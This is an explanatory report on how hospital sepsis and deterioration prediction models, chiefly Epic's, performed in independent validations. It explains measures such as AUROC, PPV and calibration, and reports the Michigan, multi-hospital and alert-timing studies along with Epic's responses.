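# Hospital sepsis and deterioration models whose weaknesses emerged only after deployment

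## What do sepsis and deterioration models do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Sepsis and deterioration models are programs inside a hospital's electronic health record that estimate, many times a day, how likely each patient is to develop sepsis or suddenly get worse. When an estimate is high enough, the software warns a nurse or doctor. The best-known models in the United States come from Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company. In 2021, 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model dates from 2018 and version 2 from 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's count that 731 hospitals were running version 2 in August 2025 and more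 than 100 health care organizations still used version 1. By then, the Michigan researchers had tested version 1 on their own patients and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported.

Sepsis and deterioration models perform a kind of triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A triage nurse does this when patients arrive at the emergency department, and software can repeat it every 15 minutes for every patient in the hospital.

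### Why sepsis is hard to catch

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection becomes so extreme that it damages its own tissues and organs. WHO's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) reports 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, a fifth of all deaths, based on data published in 2020. The signs are ordinary ones, such as fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion. Untreated, sepsis can lead to septic shock, in which blood pressure drops dangerously, and then to the failure of several organs.

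Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when given early. The main international guidance, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends antibiotics ideally within an hour for patients who have septic shock or probably have sepsis. If sepsis is only a possibility and the patient is not in shock, doctors have up to three hours, which leaves time for some quick investigation. The guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence for both deadlines as very low. One reason is that study results conflict. Most of the studies in the systematic review *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever* link delay to more deaths, but several do not.

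Treating suspected sepsis quickly can also mean giving patients antibiotics they don't need. In *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics*, more than a third of the emergency patients who received these drugs for suspected sepsis turned out to have no confirmed or suspected bacterial infection.

No test for sepsis exists, so a clinician has to judge whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ is failing, and whether the one is causing the other. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* notes that thoughtful clinicians may well disagree on all three. Laboratory cultures help, but a positive result often takes two days or more to become useful, according to *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*, by which time the deadline for antibiotics is long past. Karandeep Singh, one of the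 Michigan researchers, said in the university's 2021 release that doctors can be certain of sepsis after the fact but often cannot tell whether a patient has it while it is unfolding.

Even the doctors who treat it most often get a different answer in hindsight. Klein Klouwenberg, Cremer and colleagues (2015), in *Likelihood of infection in patients with presumed sepsis*, followed 2,579 patients whom two Dutch intensive care units had treated for sepsis on admission. Observers went back over the cases with senior doctors, using everything the hospital had learned by the time the patient left or died, including post-mortem findings. They found no infection in 13% of the patients and only a possible infection in another 30%. (These patients were in no less danger. Roughly a fifth died whether or not an infection turned up.)

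Before anyone can train a sepsis model on past patients or score its predictions, someone has to decide which patients had sepsis and the hour it began. That recorded decision is called the label. Epic and the hospitals that later tested its model used different rules to assign their labels.

### From the bedside to the alert

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model computes a new score every 15 minutes from a patient's demographic, laboratory, radiology and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). For example, a 70-year-old woman might come to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A nurse enters her heart rate and blood pressure, the laboratory posts her white cell count, and a doctor orders a chest X-ray. At ten o'clock her score is 3. By noon she is breathing faster, a new blood result has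 come in, and her score is 6.

The two public hospitals in Houston that Ostermayer and colleagues studied used a threshold of 6, meaning that the software raised an alert at any score of 6 or higher. The alert was a pop-up window that appeared only when a nurse or physician opened the patient's chart, so a score could reach the threshold some time before anyone saw a warning. A nurse or physician who sees an alert may go to the bedside, order blood cultures and start antibiotics, or may dismiss it as a false alarm. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this kind of arrangement "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. Many hospitals also let staff temporarily mute repeat alerts.

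Version 1 of the score is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure discourages large weights, which limits the influence of chance patterns in the training data. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. It combines many small decision trees (for example, is the heart rate above 110? If so, is the patient over 65?), and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 uses 66 inputs, drawn from 900 candidates. Its scores run from 0 to 100. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, but each health system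 picks its own.

A deterioration score has a broader target. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a ward patient will need an emergency team, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die, whatever the cause. Epic trained it using time windows of 12 hours for an escalation of care and 38 hours for death, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023). A sepsis alert points to a disease and a treatment, but when a deterioration score is high, staff have to work out for themselves what is wrong. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the index's use at Stanford Hospital, where the software computed it from 31 measurements every 15 minutes. A score of 65 sent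 an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes.

These models are proprietary, so Epic decides how much outsiders may see. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues noted in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) that the company had not made public the structure, parameters or training procedure of the Deterioration Index. Two years later, Byrd and colleagues could name the type of model and list its variables, but detailed demographic information about the training patients was still unavailable. By contrast, anyone can look up the rules of the National Early Warning Score, from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. A vendor's accuracy figures can also be hard to obtain. For Epic's own results on version 2, Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

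A hospital that wants to inspect such a model therefore cannot rebuild it or study the patients whose data were used to develop it, but it can collect the model's scores and compare them with what happened to its own patients.

### Accuracy in numbers

That comparison uses several measures, which can all be illustrated with one invented example. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have sepsis. Its model has a sensitivity of 60%, which means it flags 60% of the patients with sepsis, or 30 of the 50. Its specificity is 90%, which means it does not flag 90% of the 950 patients without sepsis. The other 10%, or 95 patients, get a false alert.

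Staff now have 125 alerts, of which 30 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct, here 24%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). Its inverse, here about four, is the number of flagged patients staff must check to find one real case.

Now keep the model exactly as it is and make sepsis rarer, with 10 cases in 1,000.

| Per 1,000 admissions | 50 have sepsis | 10 have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
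| Correct alerts (sensitivity 60%) | 30 | 6 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts (specificity 90%) | 95 | 99 |
| Correctly unflagged | 855 | 891 |
| PPV | 24% | 6% |
| Flagged patients per real case | 4.2 | 17.5 |

Sensitivity and specificity have not moved, yet the PPV has fallen to a quarter of what it was. The reason is that healthy patients supply the false alerts, and there are always plenty of them. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition:

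PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When a condition is rare, it also inflates the negative predictive value, which these studies often report. This is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. In the second column it is 99.6%, only slightly higher than the 99% of all patients who did not have sepsis.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. At three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalizations. At a threshold of 25, version 2 had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%.

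A hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the alert threshold. If the invented hospital does so, the model might catch 40 of the 50 cases while specificity falls to 70%. False alerts would then rise from 95 to 285, and the PPV would drop to 12%. Whether catching ten more patients justifies 190 more false alarms is a medical question that statistics alone cannot settle. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the harms of missed cases and of needless interventions. For instance, a hospital that acts whenever the risk is 10% or more accepts up to nine needless interventions for each one that was needed.

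Each threshold gives a different pair of figures, so researchers also use a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The usual one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate at every possible threshold. If each septic patient is paired with each patient without sepsis, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the septic patient has the higher score. The 50 septic patients and 950 others form 47,500 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.8 means the septic patient scores higher in 38,000 of them. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.0. Van Calster and colleagues stress that no particular AUROC makes a model useful, since the measure ignores the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

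The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are right. If every prediction were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, though a patient at 60% risk would now appear to be at 0.6%. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. A model's calibration can be poor even when its AUROC holds steady. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this in EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. By 2011 it was predicting an average risk of 7.6% for patients in Great Britain and Ireland, of whom 2.8% died, yet its AUROC had shown no systematic decline. Calibration also matters for the threshold, because the reasoning about nine needless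 interventions only works if a predicted 10% means one patient in ten. Scores on Epic's 0-to-100 scale can't be assumed to be probabilities. Tuttle and colleagues note that a score of 25 on version 2 does not mean a 25% probability.

The invented example counts each admission once, but software that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. In an encounter-level evaluation, researchers assess the model once per hospital visit, often using the highest score before sepsis began. In a prediction-level evaluation, they check whether each score was followed by sepsis within a set period, for example the next 4 or 12 hours. The same model can have quite different measured accuracy under the two methods. Researchers also report lead time, the interval between the alert and the onset or recognition of the condition. An alert may count as correct but be of no use if it appears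 after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

### Kinds of validation

The same measures can come out of very different tests, and "validated" on a product sheet may refer to any of them.

Internal validation is the easiest way to test a model's accuracy. Developers test the model on patients from the same population they used to build it, typically by holding back part of the data. They learn whether the model has picked up patterns that hold for similar patients or has only fitted the quirks of its training sample.

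External validation tests a model on patients from another place or period to find out whether it still performs well. It may well perform worse, because hospitals see different patients, measure things differently and order tests at different times. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated, because each study covers only one setting at one time. They recommend testing a model locally before any hospital starts using it.

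A hospital can run that local test silently. The model scores live patients and the software stores the scores, but staff never see them, so care doesn't change. Byrd and colleagues had such data because their health system had turned on the Deterioration Index in the background in 2020. A silent test shows whether the model works on the hospital's live data, with its gaps and late entries, before anyone relies on it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUROC and similar statistics, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in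 medicine* (2026).

In prospective validation, researchers fix the model first and then follow patients as they arrive to see whether its accuracy holds up. Silent running is one form of this, but the alerts may also be live. Wong and colleagues collected their data from the time four health systems switched to version 2, whose scores triggered real alerts while version 1 kept running silently. When alerts are live, staff may treat the patients the model flags and so change the outcomes researchers use to measure its accuracy.

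None of these tests can show whether patients fare any better. Finding out requires comparing intensive care transfers or deaths between patients whose doctors get the alerts and similar patients whose doctors do not. Gallo and colleagues call the randomized trial the gold standard here, but concede that many hospitals would find one too expensive or too difficult to run. They instead compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, reasoning that the difference between a 64 and a 65 is mostly chance. A study like this measures the combined effect of the model, the alert and the staff response. If the alerts help, the meeting between nurse and physician may contribute as much as the score that prompted it.

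## What did the first large independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model find?

The first large external validation of version 1 appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on patients of the university's health system, Michigan Medicine. Singh, who chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning there, had grown curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, which draws on a Wired report. Michigan Medicine held a license for the model, and Epic told customers it was highly accurate, but nobody independent had verified that claim.

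Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 at Michigan Medicine.

### How the researchers ran the test

The researchers analyzed stored records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults admitted between December 6, 2018 and October 20, 2019. They excluded any stay in which staff could have received the model's alerts, so that treatment prompted by an alert could not skew the results.

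The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which require signs of serious infection together with organ dysfunction. They also counted a stay if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis and showed, all within six hours, two signs of inflammation throughout the body (such as a fever and a racing heart) and one sign of organ dysfunction. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

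For the alert threshold they chose 6.

### Alerts and missed cases

The software flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

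The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and did not flag 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, or 18% of all stays, and 12% of those flagged involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). These percentages match the paper's figures as listed in Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), which also lists a negative predictive value of 95%. For comparison, 93% of all stays were free of sepsis.

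This comes to about 22 flagged patients a day over the 319 days of the study, fewer than three of whom had sepsis or would develop it. Another five septic patients a day would have set off no alert.

If staff had responded only to the first alert in each stay, they would have checked about eight patients for every real case of sepsis. Singh gave this figure in the university's press release, and it matches the table. Healthcare Innovation and Patient Safety Solutions both report 15 for the same strategy. That would require only about 465 correct alerts instead of 843, so that figure may be based on a stricter definition of a correct alert. If staff instead went back to the patient every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would make 109 checks per case.

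The researchers found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64) and poor calibration. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but some news coverage mistook it for a detection rate. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) told readers that the model "correctly identifies sepsis 63% of the time", when it caught only 33% of cases at the threshold the researchers used.

Singh said in the University of Michigan release that Epic's analysis was not mistaken and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and, according to the release, discarded scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. On Twitter, Singh asked people to stop "dunking" on Epic. He still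 thought the company's models deserved more scrutiny than most, because Epic both builds models and controls the platform on which other developers' models run.

### Did the model find patients whom doctors had missed?

The researchers looked at when each septic patient received antibiotics to see whether the model caught cases that doctors overlooked, which would make its low sensitivity matter less. They counted treatment as timely if it began before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert had the best chance of helping.

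The 183 make up 7% of all 2,552 septic stays, but much of the coverage described the percentage differently. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrote that the model identified only 7% of the septic patients whom a clinician had missed, and Patient Safety Solutions wrote the same. The right denominator for that statement is the number of septic patients who did not get timely antibiotics, which can be calculated from the published figures. The model missed 1,709 patients, of whom 60%, or about 1,025, received timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves about 684 whom neither the model nor the doctors caught in time.

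| Stays with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | Late or no antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The model flagged 183 of the roughly 867 patients whose treatment was late or never came, or about 21%. That is three times the figure reported in the press, but still not a good result. The model flagged 33% of all the septic patients, while doctors treated about 66% in time without its help.

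The second table also shows that the model flagged 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly but only 21% of those they did not, so it was better at finding the patients who least needed an alert. Some septic patients are probably easy for anyone to spot, and the model may also have picked up on the doctors' own suspicions through medication orders, which are among its inputs.

This comparison has two limitations. Doctors also raise false alarms, but the comparison covers only patients who had sepsis, so it doesn't show how many others received antibiotics they didn't need. Late antibiotics are also an imperfect sign that a doctor missed the case, because a doctor may suspect sepsis and still wait for a test result.

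Even so, the cost of reaching those 183 patients is plain enough. The software would have flagged 38 patients for each one.

### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the conclusions at once. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives". The company's fuller statement, printed in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, made several specific complaints, most of which can be checked against the data.

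Epic argued that a threshold of 6 was too low. The company told Jercich that 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would do better with a higher threshold and fewer false alarms. But 6 was within Epic's own recommended range of 5 to 8, according to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*. Singh said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the Michigan wards used 6 for live alerts and that many other institutions used 5 or 6.

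Epic was right that a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms. In the comparison that PcMED Project summarizes, alerting at a score of 8 or more gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity within the recommended range. But for the Michigan patients, raising the threshold could only have lowered sensitivity from 33%, and lowering it would have produced more alerts. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, so the choice of 6 did not affect the 0.63.

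The company also said that the study ignored the "fine tuning" a hospital must do before going live. Fierce Healthcare, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, wrote that Epic blamed the weak results on poor calibration. Whether this objection holds depends on what Epic meant by tuning, which its printed statement did not explain. A hospital can change the threshold, decide who receives the alerts, mute repeats and recalibrate the scores. These changes may make a model more useful, but they don't affect how it ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same. Improving the ranking would require new weights or new inputs.

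The two sides partly agree, because a hospital cannot tune a model until it has measured how the model performs on its own patients, as the Michigan researchers had done. Later that year, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, recommended much the same order of work. In an interview with Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, she praised MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio, for validating the model before trying it live.

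Epic also pointed to studies with better results, including one of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Healthcare Innovation, again drawing on Wired, reports that the study linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The model's accuracy looked far better there than in Michigan, with a sensitivity of 86% and a PPV of 34%. However, the Prisma researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic had. Their result fits Singh's explanation that the definition of sepsis accounts for much of the gap, so it doesn't refute the Michigan figures.

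The MetroHealth study appeared a few months after the Michigan one and had a stronger design. Its researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the alerts. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis included 598 patients, and that care teams saw the alerts for 285 of them. Barey said that septic patients in the emergency department got their antibiotics almost an hour faster. This finding is about the model combined with a pharmacist-physician team and a planned response, so it can be true even if the model ranks patients poorly.

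Barey also cited Epic's own comparison with SIRS, an older checklist based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. Epic's model identified about 10% more septic patients in time while raising alerts on 27% fewer patients. That may well be a fair reason to prefer the model to the checklist. The Michigan researchers had asked the harder question of how much the model adds to what doctors already do.

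Finally, Epic claimed the 183 patients as a success. The company said that doctors recognize many septic patients by themselves and that the model exists to find the harder cases. It said that in live use the software would probably have caught these 183, whom staff could have overlooked. This is Epic's best argument, because sepsis kills and 183 is not a small number of people. But the model did not flag about 684 other patients who were treated late. The argument also conflicts with Epic's complaint about the threshold, because the software found the 183 at a score of 6 and would probably have missed some of them at the higher setting that Epic recommended for physicians and nurses. No one saw these alerts, so it is unknown how many of the 183 would have received antibiotics sooner.

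### An earlier test in Colorado

At least one test of the model outside Epic came before the Michigan study. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with an early warning score already in use at UCHealth, a Colorado health system. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The data covered 8,206 stays at five hospitals between June and October 2017, so at least one customer had the model before its 2018 release.

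At a threshold of 5, Epic's model beat the older score on every measure Bennett and colleagues reported, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62, sensitivity of 66% against 61% and PPV of 44% against 33%. They called the model moderately accurate. Its AUROC was still below the range on Epic's information sheet, even though they identified sepsis by diagnosis codes alone.

Much of the difference between Colorado's PPV of 44% and Michigan's 12% comes from how common sepsis was. By the Colorado definition, 18% of stays involved sepsis, against 7% in Michigan. The published figures imply a specificity of about 81% in Colorado, close to Michigan's 83%. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, Colorado's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%. Michigan's lower sensitivity accounts for most of the remaining difference.

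Bennett and colleagues also found that the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the patient's first lactate test. Doctors often order this test because they suspect sepsis, so in many cases the hospital's existing procedures may already have picked the patient up. Epic said in 2021 that the model could identify sepsis "up to 4 hours earlier" than clinicians. The Colorado result does not strictly contradict this, since "up to" describes the best cases and the Colorado figure is a median. The model was also at a disadvantage in Colorado because it did not run in the emergency departments, where many septic patients first arrive, and half the patients had been in the hospital for seven hours or more before it first scored them.

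### The editorial and the limits of one health system

In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published alongside the Michigan study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued that hospitals need external validation before they rely on such tools. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, they wanted hospitals to choose openly available models over "black box" products and to have staff who can evaluate a model in their own clinical setting. A reader of the blog post *Don’t trust people selling their methods* (2023) quoted their warning that more complex prediction tools might present "insurmountable barriers to local external validation".

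The Michigan study supports the call for local testing more strongly than the call for open models. The researchers thoroughly tested a proprietary product using only its scores and their own hospital's records. An open model would have made it easier to work out why the scores were poor, but the test itself mainly required data, statistical skill and time. A university health system has plenty of all three, but a small community hospital may have none to spare, even with a published formula.

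Wong, Singh and their coauthors wrote that the model's wide adoption despite its poor performance "raises fundamental concerns about sepsis management on a national level". They urged the professional bodies that write national guidelines to make formal recommendations about such tools.

These findings came from a single academic health system, Michigan Medicine. The confidence interval around 0.63 is narrow because the study included many patients, but it measures uncertainty only for patients like those at Michigan Medicine. It does not measure how much the result might change at a hospital with a different mix of illnesses or different practices for ordering and recording tests. The study also could not show whether Michigan was typical of the hundreds of hospitals that used the model. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University later studied that question using more than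 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. By then, research had shown that the model's performance varied between hospitals, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

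## Did other hospitals and other vendor models show the same shortfall?

Other hospitals also found version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model much less accurate than Epic had reported, and at some of them it was less accurate than in Michigan. The Epic Deterioration Index came much closer to the figures Epic had reported for it.

The broadest comparison is *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell Health, a health system in New York. They searched three databases for external validations of Epic's models published between January 2018 and August 2025 and found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. They averaged the AUROCs for each model that had at least two studies.

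| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | Epic's own figure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) |
| Sepsis Model | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | no single figure (0.76–0.83) |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 (no interval) |

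The sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell below the intervals Epic reported, though the readmission model only just did, since its interval and Epic's meet at 0.73 once rounded. The model for missed appointments had the largest gap, 0.15, but Epic gave no interval for it. The comparison is a little unfair to the end-of-life model because two of its three studies covered only cancer patients. The third study followed 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82, still well short of Epic's 0.89.

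The sepsis figure combines nine results from a single hospital network with two from Michigan, the 2021 study and a later one that found an AUROC of 0.62, so its base is narrower than the 34 sites might suggest. Patel and colleagues left out papers that gave no AUROC, which rules out the Houston and North Carolina studies described below. They also warn that disappointing results may be less likely to be published, in which case the true averages would be lower.

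Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems, and that Epic advises customers to test and customize models locally. Epic is right about the age of the models. Version 2 also performed close to Epic's figures, according to Wong and colleagues, who give AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86. But hospitals had used version 1 on patients for years, and version 2's better performance doesn't explain why Epic's figures for version 1 were so high.

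### One model at nine hospitals

The nine results from one network come from a 2023 research letter by Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, which used patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. They later gave Patel and colleagues the figures for each hospital.

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
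| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |

No hospital reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. At hospitals A and B, which supplied 41% of the encounters, the model ranked patients little better than chance.

The table also shows that a pooled average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. The interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes the uncertainty in the average, and five of the nine hospitals fall outside it. Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. That percentage would be high for any set of hospitals this large, because chance matters little with so many patients. The spread across hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72, is more useful.

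Lyons and colleagues found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan. This is probably because the other patients at those hospitals more closely resembled the septic ones, since a higher rate of sepsis does not in itself change an AUROC. A chemotherapy patient with a fever, a racing heart and an abnormal white cell count is much harder to tell apart from someone with sepsis than a patient recovering from a knee operation is. The researchers similarly suggested that sepsis may be difficult to distinguish from very sick patients' other conditions.

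This fits a pattern that Van Calster and colleagues describe, in which models have more trouble sorting patients by risk when a hospital's patients are more alike. They cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build them to 0.64 in new patients. About a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike. The AUROC of Epic's sepsis model fell by about as much, which is ordinary for a medical prediction model, but unlike most of the models in that study, it was running in hundreds of hospitals.

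Differences in how hospitals measure and record data can explain some of the rest. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients matched on age, sex, weight, pain, scanner type and order priority, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had evidently relied on how the hospital handled suspected fractures. A sepsis model that uses medication orders could have a similar problem at a new hospital where doctors order drugs at different times.

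Lyons and colleagues suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis also tends to be rarer at those hospitals, which lowers the PPV, so a model might rank patients better there and still give staff more false alarms for each case it finds. A hospital also can't predict a model's accuracy from how sick its patients are. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, report that models for diagnosing ovarian cancer did better at specialist cancer centers than elsewhere.

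### Late alerts in Houston and North Carolina

AUROC doesn't measure whether alerts come early enough to help. Ostermayer and colleagues studied alert timing in the emergency departments of their two Houston hospitals, using all 145,885 adult visits in 2023. They dated the start of sepsis to a two-point rise in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, in patients for whom a doctor had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. By that definition, 5,433 visits (3.7%) involved sepsis.

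Staff received an alert in 2,253 of the visits involving sepsis, a sensitivity of 41%. Sepsis was present in 31% of all visits with an alert. Both figures look better than Michigan's, but half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

The researchers then counted an alert as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours. That left 550 correct alerts and a PPV of 7.6%. They give the sensitivity as 14.7%, but their calculation leaves out the 1,703 septic patients who had an alert at some other time. As a share of all 5,433 septic patients, 550 is 10%. (Elsewhere the paper puts 1,126 alerts in the six hours before onset, which would make it 21%. Neither figure is good.)

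Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that went off at random and judged the real one only marginally better, which seems too harsh. The two had similar specificity and negative predictive value, but any alert that rarely goes off will do well on both when sepsis is rare. The real alerts were correct 7.6% of the time, about 18 times as often as the random ones (0.41%). The scores contained information about who had sepsis, but it often came too late.

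Some of the delay may come from waiting for someone to open the patient's chart and see the pop-up. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis required. The researchers suspect that their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black, differed from those Epic used to build the model. This is a guess, because they did not compare the model's accuracy between racial groups.

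In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) tested whether Epic's model gave earlier warning than three simpler scores: the SIRS checklist, the full SOFA score, and qSOFA, which uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

The researchers used 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals in 2019 and 2020, of which 2.7% involved sepsis. For each septic patient, they found the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture and checked which scores had reached their thresholds at least 15 minutes earlier. They chose that cutoff because an antibiotic order alone raises the Epic score. The timing columns below exclude sepsis caused by COVID-19.

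| Score (threshold) | Septic patients flagged at any time | Other patients flagged | Septic patients flagged by the cutoff | Median delay after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model (8) | 85% | 27% | 20% | 68 minutes |
| SIRS (2) | 95% | 58% | 43% | 7 minutes |
| qSOFA (2) | 83% | 31% | 25% | 74 minutes |
| SOFA (rise of 2) | 97% | 57% | 37% | 28 minutes |

The model's sensitivity was 85%, far above the 33% found in Michigan despite a higher threshold, probably because the 85% counts scores from any point in the stay, even days after treatment started. Only 20% of the septic patients had reached a score of 8 before a clinician acted. With sepsis so rare, the positive predictive value was also low, at about 8%.

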